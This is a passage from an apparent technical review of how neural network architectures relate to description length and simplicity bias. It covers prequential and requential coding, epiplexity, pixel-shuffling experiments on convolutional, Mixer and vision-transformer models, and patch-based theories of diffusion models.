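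The theorem also holds for every universal machine, including U_bad, the machine with a million coin tosses built in, because a translation constant becomes negligible as K(f) grows. So we can't use the theorem to determine which short patterns a looped transformer favors.

Musat concludes that if the penalty on the norm has the right strength, the weights that minimize prediction loss plus penalty give a two-part code about as short as the best one, again in the limit. This result applies only to the global minimum, and Musat doesn't analyze whether training reaches it.

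### Why small weights do not give Solomonoff's prior

Musat shows that drawing small weights at random doesn't necessarily produce something like Solomonoff's prior, even though a small norm corresponds to a short program. Suppose one draws all the weights independently from the same distribution, for larger and larger looped transformers. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, the chance of getting a network with a small norm falls to zero. If the expected number stays finite, almost no network ever outputs anything. It remains open whether the first case still produces a useful distribution over programs.

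Assigning probabilities directly by norm also fails, because there are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, and if their probabilities shrink only with K/log2 K, the total is infinite. The close match between frequency and simplicity in the seven-input networks therefore doesn't automatically carry over to universal networks.

### Codes for transformers of growing size

Ordinary transformers have a fixed number of layers and a limited context, so no single one is universal. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) consider families of transformers with growing limits on time and memory. They call a family of two-part codes asymptotically optimal if, at every limit, its shortest code for any set of labels is at most a constant longer than the best code based on programs that run within the same limit. The constant may depend on the universal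 machine, but not on the data or the limit.

Shaw and colleagues prove that such codes exist by building an interpreter into a transformer. They store the program in a series of learned vectors placed in front of the input, and the other weights carry out the steps of a universal machine. More layers allow more steps, and more vectors allow longer programs. They then choose a code that uses |z| bits to encode the weights representing a program z of length |z|.

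The architecture alone doesn't provide this guarantee. If every weight takes the same number of bits, the description length grows with the size of the network, however short the program is. Getting close to |z| bits requires sharing weights between layers, restricting them to a few values, and fitting the number of program vectors to the program. The excess over |z| is then only the logarithm of the maximum number of vectors. Putting the program in the transformer's fully connected layers instead, with similar compression, gives a bound that grows with the square of |z|.

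A short description is also useless if training cannot find it. Shaw and colleagues tested a trainable version of their code on parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. With hand-built weights, the model part of the code took about 870 bits, and the network was 100% accurate on strings longer than those in training. Training from random weights with the same objective also fit the training strings perfectly, but it ended at 2.8 million bits and got only 60.4% of the longer strings right, barely better than the 56.4% from standard training. The general solution scored far better on the objective, so the optimizer caused this failure, whereas the standard objectives caused the failure in the experiments of Abudy and colleagues.

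### Where no translator fits

The invariance theorem does not cover a network of fixed size with weights of limited precision, because such a network can compute only finitely many functions and cannot hold a translator of arbitrary length. A function's description lengths under two such networks can differ by as much as the full length of the descriptions. If one of the networks cannot compute the function at all, as a single neuron cannot compute XOR, the difference is unbounded.

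Disagreement can also grow with the size of the input. A fully connected layer needs 9 nonzero weights per output to reproduce a 3-by-3 convolution, or about 9,200 for a 32-by-32-pixel image and 36,900 for a 64-by-64 one, ignoring the edges. The convolutional kernel stays the same size, so no constant bounds the difference for all images. A universal network could store the kernel once and reuse it.

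Networks that are not universal may instead correspond to weaker languages. Musat cites two such results from 2025. Arthur Jacot studied residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input, and related their weight norm to the size of a binary circuit that approximates the same function. Mingard and coauthors proved that the complexity of two-layer networks whose weights take only three values is equivalent to the complexity of logical formulas written as an OR of ANDs. The same function can have very different lengths when written as a circuit, a formula or a program.

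### Do architectures share a preference for simplicity?

The architectures in common use might have similar preferences even without a theorem that forces them to agree. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that they do in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The "no free lunch" theorem states that all learners have the same accuracy on unseen examples when averaged over every possible dataset. Goldblum and colleagues point out that real datasets are highly compressible, while nearly all possible ones are incompressible. A single preference for low complexity can therefore work in many unrelated fields.

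One of their experiments used convolutional networks on data with no spatial structure. They took tables of records about subjects such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each record into an image with one pixel per column. They then compressed the trained networks and used the compressed size to bound the error on new data. Under the bound they start from, a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe and has 100,000 training examples has, with 95% confidence, a true error rate at most about 19 percentage points above its training error. On the tables, the bounds accounted for most of the networks' accuracy.

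Goldblum and colleagues also defined a small language of arithmetic expressions and used it to measure the complexity of number sequences. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to sequences with short expressions, and this preference was stronger in larger versions. Untrained GPT models also favored simple sequences, so the preference doesn't come only from training data.

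These results are good evidence that quite different networks favor compressible functions over random ones. They are weaker evidence for a shared description language, because two networks that both favor simple functions can still favor different ones.

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, dispute that the preference for simple functions is a general property of networks. They gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a regular grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting functions by how quickly the output varied across the grid, by the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and by Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely. ReLU networks almost always computed simple functions, regardless of depth or the size of the weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size.

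Other components also affected complexity. Residual connections lowered it, while multiplying internal values by one another, as attention does, raised it. Layer normalization, which rescales the values within a layer, made complexity insensitive to the size of the weights. The number of units per layer made no difference. Teney and colleagues also built a network whose random functions looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but the network was practically useless because it had no bias toward simple functions.

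The same components affected the complexity of sequences generated by an untrained GPT-2, an early language model. Teney and colleagues averaged the complexity of 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens, each generated with new random weights. The standard model produced fairly simple sequences. Switching its activation function to ReLU made them simpler, while switching to tanh or sine made them more complex.

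These findings largely explain Goldblum and colleagues' findings rather than contradict them. Convolutional networks and GPT models have several of the components that favor simplicity. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers settled on those components because they suit real data, which often has simple patterns. If so, the shared preference would reflect which networks people chose to keep, and would not show that every network capable of learning must have it.

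The preference can also be a disadvantage. In one task, Teney and colleagues trained networks to classify lists of whole numbers by the remainder of their sum after division by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the correct label change more often as the sum increases. A ReLU network generalized to new lists only when the divisor was 10, though it could also fit the training data perfectly for 7 and 4. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions after the researchers tuned a prefactor, a constant that multiplies each activation function's input. Others failed even after tuning, so matching the overall level of complexity was not enough.

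The prefactor also affected which of two patterns a network relied on. Teney and colleagues trained two-layer networks on images of handwritten digits, each next to a band of colour. The target value rose with both the digit and the intensity of the colour, so a network could do well in training by using either one. With a small prefactor, networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations relied on the colour, which has the simpler relation to the target. They predicted best from the digit at an intermediate prefactor, and worse at larger ones.

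## How is the description length of data under a given network measured?

The usual method is to train the network on the data one item at a time and add up its loss on each item before training on it. The sum is the length of a prequential code, which a receiver can decode without the network's weights if it can repeat the training. This length depends on the architecture and on other choices such as the optimizer and the order of the data, so two architectures are comparable only if those other choices are handled the same way.

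### Sending labels during training

Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of some images to a receiver who already has the images. They agree beforehand on an architecture, its initial weights, an optimizer and its settings, the order of the images, and a random seed. The seed makes any random choices during training come out the same on both sides. They then repeat four steps for each image:

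1. Both run their current network on the image and get a probability for every possible label.
2. The sender encodes the correct label in −log2 p bits, where p is that label's probability.
3. The receiver decodes the label using the same probabilities.
4. Both train their network on the image and its label, so the two networks stay identical.

The total for n images is

L = −Σ log2 p_{t−1}(y_t | x_t), summed over t = 1, …, n,

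where x_t is an image, y_t is its label, and p_{t−1} is the network trained on the first t − 1 pairs. The add-one counters encoded 01010101 in the same way, with counts in place of weights.

If we plot each term of the sum against the number of items encoded so far, we get the online loss curve. Each item adds a strip one unit wide and as high as its loss, so the code length is the area under the curve. Each loss must be measured before the network trains on that item. A large network can memorize random labels and reach a training loss near zero, but it cannot predict them in advance, so with ten classes the labels will take at least about 3.32 bits each.

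The area also depends on how much data there is. Suppose network A needs 2 bits per label for the first 1,000 labels and 1 bit per label afterwards, while network B needs 3 bits and then half a bit. After 2,000 labels, A has the shorter code (3,000 bits versus 3,500). The codes are equally long at 3,000 labels, and after 10,000 labels B's is much shorter (7,500 bits versus 11,000).

Retraining after every label would take too long, so the sender transmits labels in blocks. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) retrained their networks on CIFAR-10 each time the number of transmitted labels doubled, from 10 to 40,960. They encoded the first ten labels with equal probabilities for all classes, and each later block using the network trained on all earlier blocks.

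### Why storing the weights overestimates the cost

The alternative is a two-part code with the trained weights as the model. At 32 bits per weight, encoding a network with a million weights takes 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as encoding the CIFAR-10 labels without a network.

Blier and Ollivier compared several codes on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits. For the three codes that store weights explicitly, they used networks from earlier publications and counted only the weights, so the true totals are higher.

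| Code | MNIST labels (kilobits) | CIFAR-10 labels (kilobits) | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal probabilities, no network | 199 | 166 | 10% |
| every weight in 32 bits | over 8,600 | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| pruned or rounded weights | over 400 | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| training restricted to a few random directions | over 9.28 | over 92.8 | 70% |
| variational code | 22 to 24 | 89.0 | 62% to 67% |
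| prequential code | 4.10 | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The variational code represents each weight as a probability distribution and encodes it only as precisely as needed. Its row gives ranges because the paper reports two slightly different sets of figures. Training minimizes the code length directly, but the resulting codes were about twice as long as the prequential ones on CIFAR-10 and more than five times as long on MNIST.

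The prequential code averages 0.91 bits per CIFAR-10 label, including everything the receiver needs to reconstruct the network. Encoding the weights directly takes much more space because most of their digits have little to do with the data. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network with billions of weights that starts from random values and trains on only a few items. Its weights look complicated, and pruning or rounding them removes only part of that complexity, but anyone with the random seed and the training items can recompute them exactly.

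The type of code can also affect which architecture gives the shortest description length. The variational code favored small networks, but the best prequential results came from a network with eight convolutional layers on MNIST and one with 13 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier also tried a fully connected network with two hidden layers, a very wide one with a single hidden layer, and a small network with four convolutional layers.

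### How much of the code describes the network?

The prequential code does not encode the model separately. To estimate the model's share of the total code length, a common method is to subtract the final network's loss on the same data. If the final loss is representative, this share is the area between the online loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. In the example above, A's share after 10,000 labels is 1,000 bits and B's is 2,500. B has extracted more from the data, and its total is shorter because its later predictions are better.

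Blier and Ollivier interpreted this difference as the information that the trained weights contain about the data. Their argument was informal, since the code encodes only labels, not weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved a version of the claim in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They showed that, for training without randomness, the average difference is at least the average code length of the final weights under the distribution of weights that the training procedure would produce from the same inputs if the labels varied as they do in the source of the data. The code for the weights therefore depends partly on the learner.

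The proof assumes that the trained network gives the correct labels at least as high a probability as they would have for someone who knew the weights and how training produces them. This assumption fails if the network fits the data poorly or if its weights almost completely identify the training labels. Nobody can check it directly for a realistic network. Yang and colleagues instead tested whether the difference tracks the gap between training and test performance, as their theory predicts. Across 540 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.92. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the difference was negative for three of 99 networks, all of which had failed to fit even their training data.

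### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues use the same split to define two properties of data. Let X be a random dataset, and consider all programs P on a fixed universal machine that can sample from a probability distribution over datasets and compute its probabilities within T steps. Let P* be the program that minimizes the expected length of a two-part code:

P* = argmin { |P| + E[log2 1/P(X)] }.

The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*, and it measures the structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract. The time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using P*, and it measures what still looks random to that observer.

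Finzi and colleagues illustrate the difference between entropy and epiplexity with cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 updates. With rule 15, the loss quickly reached its minimum, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. With rule 30, the loss never fell, so entropy was maximal and epiplexity negligible. With rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training, giving high epiplexity and moderate entropy. The programs that generate the three datasets are almost the same length, so program length is a poor guide to how much a network can learn from the output.

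Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. The quick method is the prequential estimate described above, which requires only a loss curve from ordinary training. They note that this estimate is the difference between two upper bounds, so it isn't itself a bound on the length of the model. They also note that the argument behind it suggests that a program of about this length exists, but doesn't guarantee that the program runs within the time limit.

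### Requential coding

Another drawback of prequential codes is that they keep growing when the data are noisy, because the noise in each new item has to be encoded even after the network has learned everything it can. Requential coding avoids this by describing a network trained on substitute data that take fewer bits to encode.

One method transmits a student network with the help of a teacher network, which usually trains on the real data. At each step, the sender and receiver use a shared seed to sample the same numbered list of candidate training batches from the student. The sender picks one, using a rule that gives the chosen batch the same distribution as a sample from the teacher, and transmits its number. Both sides then train the student on that batch, so the receiver can reconstruct the student without the teacher or the real data.

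If the teacher's distribution at step t is Q_t and the student's is P_t, the expected length of the message is about KL(Q_t‖P_t) bits. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode samples from Q_t with a code designed for P_t. It is zero when the two agree, and the message then takes only a few bits, however noisy the data are. Qiu and colleagues prove that the total is at most

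Σ [KL(Q_t‖P_t) + 2 log2(1 + KL(Q_t‖P_t)) + 5.21].

With large batches, the first term dominates. Sending a network this way can be very slow, since a divergence of 20 bits may require searching about a million candidates. But to measure the code length, one can sample batches directly from the teacher and add up the divergences. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training if the two networks have the same architecture.

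Requential codes are often orders of magnitude shorter than prequential ones. Qiu and colleagues also found that among models with the same loss, larger ones had shorter codes despite having more weights. Finzi and colleagues found that the prequential estimate of epiplexity was typically several times the requential one on the datasets they studied, but that the two estimates mostly ranked the datasets in the same order. They caution that this may not hold for other data. The requential code describes the student rather than the network that trained on the real data, and its length depends on the choice of teacher.

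### Whose structure does epiplexity measure?

The definition of epiplexity fixes a universal machine and a time limit but does not mention neural networks. Changing either the machine or the limit can change the result. The translation constant applies here too, and because a translator takes time to run, a program that meets the limit on one machine may exceed it on another.

The estimates also depend on the size of the network, the amount of training data and settings such as the learning rate. Finzi and colleagues vary these and keep the combination with the shortest two-part code within the time limit. If this code is explicit, as in requential coding, its total length is an upper bound on the minimum in the definition, apart from small overheads. The total doesn't bound the epiplexity alone, because a program that gives a shorter total could itself be longer or shorter than the network's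 description. For example, B had a shorter total than A but a larger model share.

In a footnote, Finzi and colleagues suggest restricting the programs to the models that a given architecture can reach with a given training procedure. Epiplexity would then be a property of the dataset and the learner together, which is closer to what the loss curves measure. Finzi and colleagues mainly want to compare datasets, and *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses epiplexity estimates to choose training data. Comparing architectures requires keeping the dataset fixed and varying the network.

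### What else affects the code length

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) defines the prequential code relative to a whole learning algorithm, so code length can depend on more than the architecture. Blier and Ollivier got different code lengths when they trained the 13-layer network with two procedures, even though the convolutional layers were the same. One procedure added batch normalization (rescaling values within the network using statistics from each training batch) and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images).

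The stopping time also affected the description length. With the better procedure, the network started to beat equal probabilities after about 1,000 labels but needed about 5,000 to make up for its poor early predictions. When Blier and Ollivier kept the architecture the same but let the sender choose how long to train before each block, the total fell by 23%, from 45.3 to 34.9 kilobits, including the bits needed to communicate the choices.

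Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) improved on earlier code lengths by large margins in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*. Their best method usually kept training the same network on a mixture of new and old examples instead of retraining from scratch for each block. They also adjusted the confidence of the network's predictions as training went on. Confidence matters because a label takes 10 bits to encode if the network gave it a probability of one in a thousand, however accurate the network is on other labels. For each method, they ran 250 experiments with randomly chosen settings (100 on ImageNet, a much larger image collection) and plotted the shortest code against the computation used.

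The input encoding can change the description length without clearly changing the final accuracy. In another of their experiments, each image contained a red, a green and a blue digit on top of one another, and the label was always the red digit. After training on 100,000 examples, convolutional networks that received only the red channel did not clearly outperform networks that received all three. But their code was about 300 nats (433 bits) shorter. Most of the difference came from the first 2,000 examples, before the other networks had learned to ignore the irrelevant digits.

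The code length depends on which examples come first, so *What They Do When in Doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020) averages it over several random orders. The order within each example can also matter. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games that listed either the moves or the final position first. With enough computation, both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were higher when the position came first, because the network then had to infer the moves that could have led to it.

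Pretraining is harder to account for, because the initial weights may already contain information about the data. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) writes the full description length as L(M) + L(D|M), where M is a program that implements the network and its training procedure. The prequential code measures only the second term. If the initial weights encode all the labels, the second term is close to zero and the information is in M. A pretrained network's code length therefore applies only to a receiver who already has the pretrained weights, and it isn't comparable with that of a network starting from random weights.

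### Comparing two architectures

A fair comparison uses the same items, input encoding, random orders and block boundaries for both networks, and either the same pretraining data or none. Both networks should have the same computing budget, preferably at several levels, since a network that does worse on a small budget may do better on a large one. The total should be reported at several dataset sizes because the ranking can also change with dataset size, as the example of A and B shows.

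Optimizer settings are harder to match fairly. The same learning rate may suit one architecture and work badly for the other, so it is usually better to give each the same number of attempts to find good settings. Telling the receiver which of 250 settings to use takes only 8 bits. Even with equal attempts, the comparison is between the best learners the search found for each architecture, so a small difference may disappear with more tuning.

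The prequential code length plus the length of M is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the labels given the images, up to a constant that depends on the universal machine. For small datasets, M can be a large part of the bound, and an ordinary interpreter alone would be longer than the 4,100-bit MNIST code. When two networks run on the same software, they share most of M, so a difference of thousands of bits can still be meaningful.

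The network that gives the shorter code provides a tighter upper bound and predicted the data better over the course of training. The other network's longer code is not a lower bound, and it doesn't show that the architecture cannot represent the pattern, since training may have missed a short solution, as it did in Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment.

The total description length also doesn't identify which patterns a network used, because two networks could reach the same total by using different ones. Kharitonov and Chaabouni address this by extending the same training examples according to competing rules and measuring which extension a given learner encodes in fewer bits.

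## Which image patterns are cheap for convolution and costly for other networks?

A convolutional network can encode a pattern compactly if the pattern fits within a small neighbourhood and can appear anywhere in the image, as edges, corners and textures do. A fully connected network has to learn such a pattern separately at every position. Networks that cut the image into patches fall between these two. Researchers can measure the difference by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way, which destroys the neighbourhoods but loses no information.

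### One shuffle for every image

Suppose we apply the same random rearrangement of pixel positions to every training and test image in a large dataset of 32-by-32 images, such as CIFAR-10. The dataset's Kolmogorov complexity hardly changes, because describing the rearrangement of 1,024 positions takes at most about 8,770 bits.

The shuffle makes no difference to a fully connected network either. Each unit in its first layer has a separate weight for each pixel, so if the weights move with their pixels, every weighted sum stays the same. Random initialization draws all these weights from the same distribution, so the rearranged weights are as likely a starting point as the original ones.

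Shuffling the pixels removes the structure that a convolutional network relies on. A 3-by-3 kernel combines a pixel with its eight neighbours, but after the shuffle each original neighbour has less than a 1% chance of still being next to it. The kernel now combines pixels from unrelated parts of the picture, and weights that suit one position don't suit the next.

*Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) reports this test on MNIST digits. A convolutional network reached 99.5% accuracy on the original images, but learned more slowly on the shuffled ones and stayed less accurate. A fully connected network, built from only the last layers of the convolutional one, did almost equally well on both. It outperformed the convolutional network on the shuffled digits throughout training, so the convolutional layers hurt performance on those images.

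### Networks that cut images into patches

*MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) introduced a network that uses neither convolution nor attention. Mixer cuts an image into 16-by-16-pixel patches and multiplies each patch by the same matrix to get a list of features. It then alternates between small fully connected networks that combine the features within a patch and others that combine the same feature across patches.

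Mixer and a ResNet, a convolutional network with residual connections, were trained on a private collection of 300 million labelled images. Their features were then tested by fitting a linear classifier to five examples of each ImageNet class. Rearranging the patches and shuffling the pixels within every patch in the same way did not change Mixer's results, but it significantly reduced the ResNet's accuracy. Shuffling pixels across the whole image reduced Mixer's accuracy by about 45% and the ResNet's by about 75%. These are almost certainly relative drops, since a ResNet of this size reached only 73.7% on ImageNet even after fine-tuning on the full training set.

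The first shuffle doesn't affect Mixer, for the same reason that shuffling doesn't affect a fully connected network. Rearranging the pixels within a patch is equivalent to reordering the columns of the matrix, and the layers that work across patches have separate weights for each patch position. *Privacy-Preserving Image Classification Using Vision Transformer* (2022) uses similar properties to classify encrypted images with a vision transformer (ViT), a network that applies attention to patches. Shuffling the whole image hurts these networks more because each patch then contains 256 pixels from across the image, in a different arrangement for each patch, so no single matrix suits every patch.

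A ViT can also learn which patches belong together. Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, shuffled square blocks of CIFAR-100 images. Two convolutional networks did badly when the blocks were small, while a ViT with 2-by-2 patches did equally well with and without shuffling. The ViT learns a list of numbers, called a position embedding, for each patch position. After training on shuffled images, the similarities between these embeddings seemed to have no spatial pattern. But when Jelassi and colleagues reversed the shuffle, patches that were neighbours in the original images had similar embeddings. The blocks were never smaller than the ViT's patches, so this experiment did not test a full pixel shuffle.

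*An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024) reports how swapping pixels affected the ImageNet accuracy of a ViT with 16-by-16 patches. Accuracy was 82.8% with intact images. Swapping 10,000 pairs of pixels, about 40% of the image, lowered it only to 80.5%, but swapping 25,000 pairs, nearly the whole image, lowered it to 57.6%.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that much of this loss comes from weight sharing, because the shuffle removes the common structure that lets one set of weights serve every patch. They removed locality but kept weight sharing by treating each pixel as a separate item and giving it a position embedding that started out random. This network has no built-in information about which pixels are close together, so shuffling every image the same way would only change which embedding goes with which pixel. On intact CIFAR-100 images, a small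 version reached 86.4% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for the same network with 2-by-2 patches.

High accuracy therefore doesn't require built-in locality, but doing without it takes much more computation. An attention layer compares every pair of items, so a 32-by-32 image requires about a million comparisons when each item is a single pixel, 16 times as many as when each item is a 2-by-2 patch. A 224-by-224 image requires 2.5 billion comparisons with single pixels and 38,416 with 16-by-16 patches.

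### How many examples the pixel grid saves

A fully connected network can imitate a convolutional one, so a proof that convolution needs fewer examples has to take training into account. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) gives such a proof. It treats an image as a point in a space with one axis per pixel. Shuffling the pixels reorders the axes, which is a special case of an orthogonal transformation, one that rotates or reflects the space. In general, such a transformation replaces each pixel with a weighted mixture of all the pixels.

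Let W be the first-layer weights of a fully connected network, x an image written as a vector of pixel values, and R a rotation of that vector. If the image becomes Rx and the weights become WRᵀ, the weighted sums stay the same, because WRᵀRx = Wx. If the two networks start with weights matched in this way, gradient descent keeps them matched at every step. If the initial weights are independent draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero, WRᵀ is as likely a starting point as W. Rotating all the training and test images by R therefore leaves the distribution of the network's predictions over random starting weights unchanged. This means training cannot favour a rule about individual pixels over the same rule about arbitrary rotated mixtures of pixels.

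Li and colleagues construct a task for which a learner with no preferred axes needs more examples. The 2d inputs are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the label indicates whether the sum of the squares of the first d inputs is greater than that of the last d. Rotating the inputs doesn't change their distribution, so a learner with no preferred axes needs as many examples for this task as it would if the task could be any rotated version of this one.

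The rotated versions include a family that varies along d(d − 1)/2 independent directions. With 1,024 inputs, d is 512, which gives 130,816 directions. Telling these versions apart to a fixed accuracy takes a number of bits proportional to d². Each label provides at most one bit, so the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to d².

The number of examples a two-layer convolutional network needs depends on the desired accuracy but not on d. The network applies the same operation to every input and pools the results over blocks of neighbouring inputs. With one block for each half of the input, the network has only a few weights left to learn, and gradient descent on the second layer is enough to find them.

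The d² bound applies to fully connected networks of any depth and width if the first layer starts from independent normal weights. It covers training by gradient descent, with or without momentum or a penalty on the squared weights. The gap is for one artificial task whose two halves match the pooling blocks, so we can't infer from it how many fewer examples convolution needs on photographs. But convolutional networks also did consistently better when Li and colleagues ran a similar task on CIFAR-10 images, in which the label depended on which of two colour channels had the larger sum of squares.

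The proof depends only on the first layer, so the d² bound also applies to a convolutional network with a fully connected layer added in front. The added layer makes the network immune to shuffling. It could undo a shuffle of 1,024 pixels with only 1,024 nonzero weights, one per pixel, but training would have to find them.

The d² result doesn't cover Adam, a widely used optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, because training with Adam depends on which axes describe the image, though not on their order. For learners of this kind, Li and colleagues use the task of telling whether two white pixels in an otherwise black row of d pixels are adjacent or have one pixel between them.

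Any learner whose performance doesn't depend on pixel order needs at least d/10 examples to bring its expected error down to a quarter on a row of d pixels, which is more than 100 examples for 1,024 pixels. A convolutional network that fits its training examples needs at most 9 of them for a 99% chance of learning a perfect rule, however long the row is. If we shuffled the row, the white pixels would no longer be next to each other or one apart, and the convolutional network would lose this advantage.

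### What an untrained network already prefers

Convolutional networks are biased towards natural images even without a dataset to learn from. *Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) gave a randomly initialized network a fixed block of noise as input, then adjusted its two million weights by gradient descent to make its output match a single target image. The targets were a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise.

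The error fell much faster for the first two targets than for the last two. The photograph and its shuffled copy contain the same pixel values, so the difference in speed must come from how the pixels are arranged. The network could eventually fit even noise, so "cheap" here refers to the number of training steps, not to what the architecture can express.

Ulyanov and colleagues used this effect to remove noise from photographs. They fitted the network to a noisy photograph and stopped before it reproduced the noise. On nine test images, the average of the outputs from the last steps scored 30.43 decibels on a standard measure of image quality, where higher is better. Two established methods that also need no training data scored 30.26 and 31.42.

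Part of this preference is for smoothness. Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, found that the network fits slow variations across the image before fine detail, so stopping early filters out the detail. Learned local filters aren't essential, though. *Deep Decoder* (2018) describes an untrained network without convolution that also removes noise, partly because it has too few weights to fit much of the noise. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) explains that removing several parts of a standard convolutional network, including all trainable filters wider than one pixel, produces this network. These results suggest that image-generating networks have a built-in preference, but convolution is only one possible source of it.

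### Patch mosaics in image generators

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. During training, it receives noisy versions of real images and learns to estimate the originals. With a finite training set, the best estimate is a weighted average of the training images. A model that always used this estimate would only reproduce those images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, ask why trained models produce new images instead.

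Their answer is that convolution prevents the network from computing the best estimate. They impose two restrictions. Under locality, the estimate for a pixel can depend only on a square patch around it. Under translation symmetry, the same rule has to apply at every position. The best remaining estimate of the pixel's original value is

Σ w_p c_p, with w_p proportional to exp(−‖y − ap‖² / 2(1 − a²)).

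The sum runs over all patches p of that size in the training images, c_p is the central pixel of p, and y is the noisy patch around the pixel in question. The noising process multiplies the original image by a, which is between 0 and 1. The weights w_p add up to 1 and are largest for training patches that resemble the noisy patch.

Different parts of the picture can now follow patches from different training images. Suppose the training set contains one all-black and one all-white image. The unrestricted estimate can produce only these two images. With 3-by-3 patches, the restricted estimate can produce any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it.

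Kamb and Ganguli generated images from the same noise with their formula and with trained convolutional networks, then compared the images in pairs. On four datasets of small images, the median r² (roughly, the share of the variation between pixels that the theory predicts) was between 0.89 and 0.96. The theory also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of a garment develop without information about one another.

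Kamb and Ganguli fitted only one part of the theory to the trained networks, the schedule by which the patch size shrinks as the image forms. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) describes such schedules as manually tuned. Convolutional networks also differ in which version of the theory fits them best. For face images, a version without translation symmetry better predicted the outputs of a UNet, in which every output can depend on the entire image, including its borders. The version with translation symmetry was a better fit for the ResNet, in which an output could depend on at most 17 by 17 pixels.

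They then applied the unchanged theory to a UNet with attention layers, trained on CIFAR-10. Over 100 images, the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the estimate that reproduces training images. In many cases, the network produced a recognizable object where the theory predicted a less coherent mosaic with a similar layout. The local theory therefore explains a good part of these outputs, but the network still contained convolutional layers, so the result doesn't show how well the theory would fit a pure transformer.

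The data may also explain some of the locality. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) notes that if image statistics are the same at every position, the best linear denoiser is a convolution. The correlations between pixels determine how wide its filter must be. Real images also have longer-range dependencies that a linear method misses. According to *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026), a local method is enough when distant pixels add little information to what nearby ones provide.

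A network without built-in locality could therefore learn a local rule from photographs. If the pixels of every photograph were shuffled in the same way, the informative pixels would be just as few but scattered too far apart for a small kernel to cover.

### How more data changes the advantage

Built-in locality reduces the number of examples a network needs, so it should matter less when examples are plentiful. Tolstikhin and colleagues trained networks on 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of their 300 million images, keeping the number of training steps the same. On the smallest portion, about 9 million images, the Mixers overfitted strongly and the ResNet less so. With more data, the larger Mixers improved faster, while the ResNet levelled off.

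Convolutional networks can still be competitive at scale. Among the models in the comparison that had trained on the full collection, the convolutional network NFNet-F4+ had the highest ImageNet accuracy, at 89.2%, compared with 88.6% for the best ViT and 87.9% for the best Mixer. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) notes that early ViTs beat ResNets after training on very large datasets, but that ResNets achieved similar accuracy once researchers trained them with modern methods.

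Adding spatial structure to transformers helps most when data are scarce. *IBiT* (2025) reports that vision transformers with learned masks that imitate convolution are significantly more accurate on small datasets. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) found only marginal gains from a built-in spatial bias when training larger models on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images. But the same bias substantially improved the accuracy of models fine-tuned on limited data, even those with hundreds of millions of weights.

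Pretraining matters as well as dataset size. In *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026), a convolutional network and a ViT trained from scratch on microscope images of cells reached 88% and 87.8%. Pretraining made more difference than the choice between them, so comparing a pretrained network with one trained from scratch is a poor test of the effect of architecture.

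The training procedure can matter just as much. On CIFAR-100, which has only 50,000 training images, Nguyen and colleagues' small ViT with 2-by-2 patches scored 11 points higher than a larger ViT with the same patch size from earlier work. Removing the patches added less than 3 points.

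## Do recurrent, convolutional and attention networks infer different rules from the same sequences?

Recurrent, convolutional and attention networks often infer different rules when the training data fit several rules equally well. From a single example, a recurrent network can learn to count symbols, while convolutional and attention networks only repeat the output they trained on. In experiments on sentence structure, the training objective can matter more than the architecture. The best-supported difference in larger models is that attention can look up any earlier symbol, while a recurrent network has to keep what it needs in a fixed-size state.

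### Four ambiguous tasks

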